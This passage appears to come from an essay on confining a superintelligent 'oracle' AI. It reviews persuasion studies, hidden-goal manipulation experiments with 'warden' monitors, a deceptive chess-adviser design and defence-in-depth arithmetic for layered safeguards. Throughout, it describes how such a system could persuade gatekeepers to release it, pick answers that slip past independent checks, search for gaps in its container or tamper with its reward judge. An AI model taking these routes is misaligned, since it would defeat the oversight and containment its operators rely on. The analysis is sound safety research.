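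Supplying facts worked better than using psychology. Models told to provide plenty of information were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, while details about the individual added less than one point. In fact-checking, 81% of all claims were rated accurate, but about 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16% in the average one. Lying does not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling one model to invent facts made it no more convincing. More probably, models get a larger share of their claims wrong when they make many.

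A second team led by Hackenburg compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid the debaters to prepare (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). 43 of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The last column of the table compares each persuader with the unrestricted AI in the same study.

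| Persuader | Average words per reply | Average delay | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

Once the AI had to write like a human, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence for limiting the length of an oracle's answers, at least against systems like these. The experiment cannot rule out that a superintelligence would need fewer words because it could choose better ones.

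Listeners' feeling that the other side had "lied or made things up" barely correlated with the share of false claims in the conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) found something similar with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People the model had persuaded to believe the theory rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterward.

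All these conversations were openly about the disputed subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that hid its purpose. First, 3,160 people used it for ordinary tasks for a month. Then, for eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

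The covert chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to persuade. Only 60% of its users saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. If the other 40% were unaffected, the effect on those who did see it was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. This gives an oracle's operators a reason to use fixed questions and not allow open chat. An oracle that can only answer the question it is given has few natural opportunities to discuss its own release. Reviewers who invite it to argue for its release recreate the conditions of the open conversation.

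### From changing an opinion to winning a release

An oracle could slightly improve a gatekeeper's opinion of it without persuading the gatekeeper to release it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in 14,779 people. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But across versions of the AI, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing. Supplying information was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The AI got people to act mainly when they already supported the cause.

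Given this finding, a laboratory can learn little about the risk of release from results about opinions. A gatekeeper who already half believes that the oracle deserves more freedom may need little persuasion to release it, and a test of how easily her opinions change would not detect this. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and nobody has measured how often an AI can persuade trained staff to break a rule whose purpose they understand.

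In the closest experiment so far, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026, *LLM Wardens*) gave 120 people four decisions each to make with an AI's help. In two of each person's decisions, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate or pick a fund with a high broker's fee. In one scenario, a coding assistant tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. Across all four scenarios, the AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65% of the time. When a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation, the rate fell to 30%. For the file request alone, the warden reduced the rate by 39 percentage points.

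These users did not know that their assistant was hostile, while an oracle's gatekeeper would assume so from the start. That suspicion probably helps. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before the conversation gave some protection. But average protection is a poor measure of the worst case, because an oracle needs to succeed only once. If a gatekeeper had a 1% chance of giving way in each conversation, and the conversations were independent, the chance of giving way at least once in a hundred conversations would be 63%.

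### Can people judge answers beyond their own ability?

The reviewer's first task, approving good answers, raises a different difficulty. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz experiment with 1,242 participants. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for answering correctly, and human persuaders earned money for steering them to the assigned answer.

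| Persuader | Quiz takers followed it to the right answer | Quiz takers followed it to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% |
| Paid humans | 85% | 35% |

The quiz takers could partly tell true advice from false, since they followed true advice far more often. The AI was also not responsible for all of the 46%, because some people would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. Its influence weakened as the quiz went on and people saw that it was unreliable. This protection depends on the AI making early mistakes, which an oracle with a hidden aim could avoid.

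Many answers people want from an oracle are harder to judge than quiz answers, so reviewers might ask another AI to help. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton examine whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste in experiments with that of human experts. Any such comparison needs someone to decide what counts as good judgement. If no expert fully understands a proposal, the experts might agree and still be wrong, and an AI that matched them perfectly would make the same mistake.

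A weaker AI may still help with the narrower job of spotting manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the users. Capable adversaries reached their hidden goals in 34.7% of cases without a warden and 12.3% with one. Wardens much weaker than the adversary still cut its success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. Perhaps a warden can notice pressure or a one-sided account without knowing which investment is best.

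That is encouraging, but the gaps were between commercial models from roughly the same period. The warden was also least effective in the hiring scenario, where manipulation can look like an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths. Choosing a compound is closer to hiring than to a request for file access. Warnings also made users 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision when the assistant was honest. If the answer is only "613", it contains no manipulation for the warden to detect.

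### Learning from untrustworthy chess advisers

Chess offers a safe way to study advice from a superhuman system, because programs already play far better than any person. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes randomly giving a player either a friendly adviser, meant to help the player win, or a deceptive one, meant to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each adviser but not which one they have. The odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than always following it.

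The interesting question is whether a player can do better than either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player wins half her games alone. If she follows every suggestion, she wins 95% with a friendly adviser and 5% with a deceptive one. Blind obedience then pays only if the adviser is friendly more than half the time. Now suppose that she accepts only moves whose point she can see, and wins 60% with a friendly adviser and 48% with a deceptive one. If p is the chance that the adviser is friendly, listening pays when

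0.60p + 0.48(1 − p) > 0.50,

which means that p only has to exceed one in six. She gives up most of what the friendly adviser could teach her, but can use advice from a much less trustworthy source.

Miller and colleagues want to find such thresholds by experiment. They would first train AI players in all the roles, then let people take the player's role. To see whether advice has any effect, they would have the player choose a move before hearing the adviser, then keep it or switch to a suggested one. They could vary the gap in skill by changing the adviser's computing power, and measure how much useful advice remains as the gap grows. They could also test longer messages, follow-up questions, or a debate between a friendly and a deceptive adviser.

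Both advisers would have to understand people as well as chess. The deceptive one must suggest moves that look good but fail several turns later, and it loses its influence if the player sees through one too early. The friendly one has trouble persuading the player, because the best move can look absurd to a human and the deceptive adviser can copy anything the friendly one says to prove its good intentions. Similarly, an honest oracle advising a laboratory might have to recommend its second-best compound because nobody would believe that the best one would work.

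The proposal includes no results, and Miller and colleagues consider the oracle approach as a whole "only moderately promising". Chess is also easier for the reviewer than overseeing a superintelligence, because the rules are known, every game soon has a clear result, and losing does no harm. A strategy that wins more games on average could still be unsafe to rely on if a single bad answer could do irreversible damage. Bad results in chess would still be informative, because if players could not benefit from an untrusted adviser under such easy conditions, reviewers of a superintelligence could hardly expect to do better.

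### Dependence, haste and rivalry

Reviewers may also become less careful without any manipulation. Suppose the laboratory asks 5,000 questions a year and one answer in 10,000 is harmful. A perfectly attentive reviewer would then find a harmful answer about once every two years. Between those finds, her checking would look like wasted time to her employer.

Her ability to check the oracle's answers may fade as well. If the oracle chooses every compound for ten years, the chemists who once made such choices will retire, and their successors will have had no practice. The laboratory can then no longer reject an answer and rely on its own judgement. If this happened across a whole economy, an oracle could become too useful to switch off. A partial remedy, taken from the chess design, is for the chemists to name their own choice before they read the oracle's. This would keep them in practice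 and show how often they defer to it.

The persuasion experiments support waiting as a defence, but haste removes it. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A rule against deciding on a change to the confinement within a month of reading the oracle's case for it would let much of the effect wear off. Yudkowsky's game doesn't allow a real delay, because a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think is told that a week has passed.

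A month is a long time to wait if another laboratory is working on the same disease. Each director may prefer that both laboratories review carefully, yet still cut corners for fear that the other will. Rivalry also lets the oracle argue for haste without lying. It can point out that a competitor has fewer safeguards, or that patients will die during the delay. Training reviewers to spot lies would not protect against these arguments. Only a rule that reviewers follow even when given good arguments for breaking it would help, and a hurried organisation will want to relax that rule first. Laboratories could agree on a common waiting period so that none loses its lead by waiting, but each would need a way to check that the others comply.

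### Why keep human review?

Reviewers are still useful against failures that are easy to see. A badly trained oracle might answer a question about compounds with a request for network access, or recommend a well-known poison. A reviewer can reject either answer without superhuman judgement. Less capable systems will probably make such mistakes before more capable ones learn to avoid them, and a reviewer who catches one gives the developers a reason to halt the project and find the cause.

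Review also leaves a record if the laboratory files every question, answer, verdict and reason. When the trial of compound 613 fails in its second month, investigators can return to that record. They may find that the toxicologist had doubts, or that the oracle's last 40 answers all favoured one supplier. The oracle loses its memory at every reset, so over time the laboratory can learn more about the oracle's habits than the oracle learns about the laboratory's. The role-plays left no such record, so more than twenty years later nobody can study why those gatekeepers gave in.

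A record cannot undo a release, and it helps only if somebody reads it in time. It also preserves whatever the oracle wrote, so a persuasive answer that one careful reviewer resisted could later reach somebody who is untrained and not forbidden to reply. The laboratory would therefore have to guard its archive almost as closely as the machine.

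## How the layers fail together

A layer does not have to be perfect if another one catches what it misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Designers of nuclear power plants, for example, try to make normal operation reliable, but they also install monitoring and prepare emergency plans in case it fails. People often picture the layers as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each hole is a condition in which one safeguard fails, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

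### What stacking achieves

Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much the combined risk depends on whether safeguards fail in the same circumstances. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times (0.1¹⁰). If they always fail in the same circumstances, the combined risk is still one in ten, and nine of the safeguards add no protection.

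Real layers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that one condition defeats every layer at once, and that it has a 1% chance of occurring. Otherwise each of n layers fails one time in ten, independently of the rest. The total risk is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ.

| Number of layers | Independent failures | One shared condition with a 1% chance | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10% |
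| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

A shared failure is a condition that defeats several layers at once. In the third column, the risk cannot fall below 1% however many layers are added. Going from three layers to ten lowers it by only a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the chance of the shared failure would lower it by half a point. Finding a shared failure can therefore be worth more than adding another safeguard.

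Overlap between failures also affects which safeguard to add next. Suppose an existing layer fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons leaves a 3% chance, so the less reliable safeguard is the better addition. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer techniques with unusual weaknesses to more reliable ones that fail in the same situations as the other safeguards.

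### Why independence is hard to get

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. The paper also cites evidence that different AI models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Checking one oracle with another may therefore work less well as oracles become more capable, which is when operators most need the check.

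Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents miss the same dangerous actions, using 560 proposed actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of them would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules combined with one AI judge missed 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts. Adding more rules cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the combined system, because the judges would have stopped every dangerous action that the new rules caught. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from their similar construction and how much from the difficulty of the cases.

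Nobody in that study was trying to get past the checks, but an oracle might. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of harmful answers. A harmful answer that an oracle produces by accident will pass all three about once in a thousand times. But among 10,000 possible harmful answers, about ten would pass all three, and an oracle that understands the layers can look for one of those ten. Multiplying the failure rates is therefore a reasonable way to estimate the risk from accidents, but a poor way to estimate the risk from deliberate attempts.

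### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax", the cost of making a system safe, usually in lost performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Systems learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
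- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to many others.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training fails to carry over to new situations.

The table counts the conditions that defeat each technique in their summary chart.

| Technique | How it works | Defeated by | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People score the model's outputs | 5 | 0 |
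| AI feedback | Another model scores them against written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AI systems, and training combines their skills in a stronger one | 2 | 0 |
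| Scientist AI | Training aims at honest prediction without goals | 1 | 2 |

The three techniques at the top of the chart have a low safety tax and fit the usual way of training models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Poor generalisation from training defeats all seven techniques except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, because poor generalisation is the only condition on the chart that clearly defeats both. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses but a high safety tax.

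Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their chart and discussion don't always agree. The chart marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the discussion they accept that the AI systems it uses may be prone to both. The chart leaves open whether jumps in ability would defeat Scientist AI, but in the discussion they conclude that such jumps would. The chart also shows whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely the condition is.

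More importantly, they study alignment techniques, which shape a system through its training and design, and deliberately leave out monitoring and evaluation. Only one of their seven techniques, Scientist AI, is a design for answering questions. Applying their method to boxes, short answers and reviewers is therefore an inference, though the arithmetic is the same for any kind of safeguard.

### The oracle's layers side by side

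The next table shows whether each layer would still limit the harm if a given condition held. "Partly" means the layer would reduce the harm or make it less likely, but not reliably prevent it. The entries are judgements, and a reader could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Layer | The container has a gap | Staff can be persuaded | The oracle has a hidden learned goal | Harm appears only across many answers | Someone puts a true answer to bad use |
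|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, verified container | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training with no stake in outcomes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Reward only for unread answers | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Careful choice of questions | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Short answers from a list | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Audits, comparison and proof | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
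| Human review | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

A gap in the container defeats six of the seven layers. Most of them control what comes through the answer channel, so they can't stop a system that has found another way out. The counterfactual reward also fails, because a system with outside access could interfere with the judge that scores it. The exception is training with no stake in outcomes, because a system without aims of its own has no reason to use the gap.

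This training and the container are the most independent pair of layers on the list. The container's guarantee doesn't depend on assumptions about the system's motives. Moon and Varshney point out that stealing a model's weights, making irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring software all require actions that cross the container's boundary, so a verified container can block them however cleverly the system planned them. Together, the two layers cover the first three conditions.

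Even the container and the oracle's training are not fully independent safeguards. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the container has a gap that could lead to accidental harm, and a 10% chance that training has left the oracle with a hidden goal. If these failures were independent, the chance of both would be 0.5%. But a hidden goal gives the oracle a reason to search for gaps. If a determined search succeeded half the time, the chance of both would be 5%, ten times higher.

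Training a system to have no stake in outcomes and rewarding it only for unread answers both assume that training produces the intended motives, so a hidden goal defeats both. A laboratory also could not combine the two methods as their designers describe them, because a counterfactual oracle learns from the results of its own answers, and Bengio and colleagues rule out training their predictor that way.

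More of the layers depend on human judgement than the table suggests. People write the list of permitted answers, choose the questions, decide which answers to audit and interpret disagreements between two oracles. If they all share a false belief about toxicity, several layers that look separate will fail together. A proof checker is a useful exception because nobody can persuade it, but it can only check answers written as formal proofs.

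None of the layers fully protects against the last two conditions. Containers and audits deal with individual actions or answers, so they can allow every step of a slow drift into dependence on the system. A true answer passes every test for truth, but its effects depend mostly on who reads it.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Adding a layer can also make an existing one less effective. The clearest example is limiting the oracle to short answers, which weakens human review. A toxicologist who reads only "613" has no reasoning to examine, so her review depends almost entirely on the test results. The laboratory could let the oracle add one of 16 coded reasons that chemists wrote in advance, such as "blocks this enzyme". This would give her something to investigate and add only four bits to the answer, but the codes could not explain an idea the chemists had never had.

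Comparing several oracles makes confinement harder. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes keeping many different superintelligent systems in separate boxes, and lists the higher chance of at least one escape as a limitation. If each of five boxes independently had a 1% chance of failing over the life of a project, the chance of at least one failure would be 4.9%. To be worthwhile, comparison would have to prevent more harm than the extra boxes add. Comparison can also undo the counterfactual reward unless all the oracles share one random draw.

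Withholding information about people from the oracle conflicts with using it to predict harm. If Scientist AI's predictor had been trained only on chemistry, its guardrail could not predict what readers would do with an answer.

Some safeguards conflict only because of the order in which they are applied. If reviewers know that an answer has already passed an audit and a comparison, they may look at it less closely, and their verdict then adds little to the earlier checks. The laboratory can easily avoid this by having reviewers write down their verdicts before they see the other results.

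### Compound 613 passes every layer

Suppose the laboratory uses every layer it can combine. The oracle runs in a sealed room, and its container can display only a number from 1 to 1,024, always after the same delay. The director asks which of 1,024 compounds will score highest in the overnight test on cells. One night in ten, a random draw hides the answer, the laboratory tests all the compounds, and a program scores the oracle's hidden choice. Tonight the answer is visible, and the oracle names compound 613.

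A second oracle, built by another developer and kept in its own box under the same draw, names compound 88. The laboratory tests both compounds that night, along with 25 others chosen at random, and 613 does best. The chemist and the toxicologist each approve 613 in writing without seeing the test results or each other's verdict. The board that holds the keys never sees the oracle's answer. The director orders a trial.

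The layers have excluded a good deal. The oracle had no way to send an argument for its release, and the laboratory would probably have noticed a poor choice that did badly in the cell test. But several risks remain:

- The checks confirmed how 613 affects cells. If it damages the liver after a year of treatment and nobody has recorded that effect, both oracles and the toxicologist will probably have missed it.
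- If the cell test cannot separate the best 20 compounds, an oracle with a hidden goal can choose among them at almost no cost to its score. That leaves it about 4.3 of the original 10 bits, enough to favour one supplier or one line of research.
- The chemists may have built this year's list around the oracle's earlier recommendations. Each of those could have passed the same checks.
- Once the laboratory publishes its results, anyone can misuse them.

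The laboratory has also made the oracle less useful in order to make it safer. It asked a question it could have answered by running the full cell test that night, so the oracle only saved it some work. The layers are much weaker for the question the director really cares about, which is whether a compound will cure patients.

### Will competitors drop the safeguards?

A laboratory that confines its oracle this tightly will work more slowly than a rival that does not, and may abandon the most burdensome layers to keep up. In Dung and Mai's extreme example of this safety tax, AI systems as limited as those of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing more capable would fail because too many people would gain by ignoring it. Genewein and colleagues describe a longer-term version of this competitive pressure, in which countries and companies that adopt powerful technology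 expand while those that resist it lose influence.

Developers' published safety plans already varied widely when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them. Scores for containment, meaning security measures, ranged from 0% (xAI and Naver) to 74%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify that their measures were sufficient, and each scored 25% for it. The scores are a year old and cover written plans, so they are weak evidence of what the companies do now. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

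Some of the layers take very little effort to add, such as restricting a display to whole numbers, drawing audits at random and writing verdicts separately. Bengio and colleagues go further and argue that the same constraints make their predictor both accurate and safe, so developers would not have to choose between accuracy and safety. Dung and Mai doubt this, and expect systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future. Nobody has yet trained the predictor, so the disagreement remains open.

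Layers that are easy to adopt are not enough if they all have the same weaknesses, as the three easiest techniques in Dung and Mai's comparison nearly do. A hurried laboratory would probably keep the sealed machine and the human reviewer but drop the short answers and the erasures. The oracle would then write long, persuasive reports, and neither remaining layer would protect the staff from being persuaded. Competition could therefore weaken the safeguards more than one would expect from the number of layers dropped.

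The other reply is that competition can reward care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that there is a commercial race to the bottom but describes a "Race to the Top" that counteracts it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, and such pressure works best for practices that recruits or customers can see. Amodei also wants legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded outside evaluators at every leading developer.

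Legal requirements seem the stronger answer, because a burden that every competitor bears gives none of them an advantage. But they work only where the law applies, and Genewein and colleagues warn that development may move to countries with looser rules. Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded projects, which do not have to keep up with commercial rivals and could accept a higher safety tax.

### Is one safe oracle enough?

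Even if one laboratory keeps every layer in place, another may build an unconfined system. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that any one of several routes could lead to disaster, so blocking one does not make the world safe. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) concludes that even a foolproof method of control would need global enforcement, against military and commercial incentives.

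The objection is correct, but it does not make confinement pointless. A laboratory that confines its own oracle at least prevents the disaster that oracle would have caused. Defenders of confinement also hope that an oracle could help with the wider problem. Sarma and Hay note that it might help researchers with the technical and conceptual difficulties of designing safe autonomous systems. A project with the only superintelligent oracle might use its lead to solve those difficulties before anyone else builds something dangerous.

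That hope depends on how long the lead lasts. Miller and colleagues expect the oracle approach to work for only a short period at best, though they think the stakes justify studying it. A careful developer cannot easily extend that period by waiting. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's decision to delay one training run by six weeks, while its other research continues, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the forecasting model used for this estimate slightly understates the delay. Lifland also believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* likewise ask the US government to support an international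 effort to develop tools for a joint slowdown.

The help that defenders want also conflicts with the layers that make it safe to ask. A method for building safe autonomous AI would be long, hard to test and full of new ideas, so asking for one fails most of the tests for a safe question. Operators could still ask the oracle to prove theorems that people have stated, or to pick which known objection to a plan deserves attention. Both would help researchers who already have a promising plan. Researchers without one would have to ask the oracle for a plan in free text, and then rely on the human reviewers whom such text is most likely to mislead.
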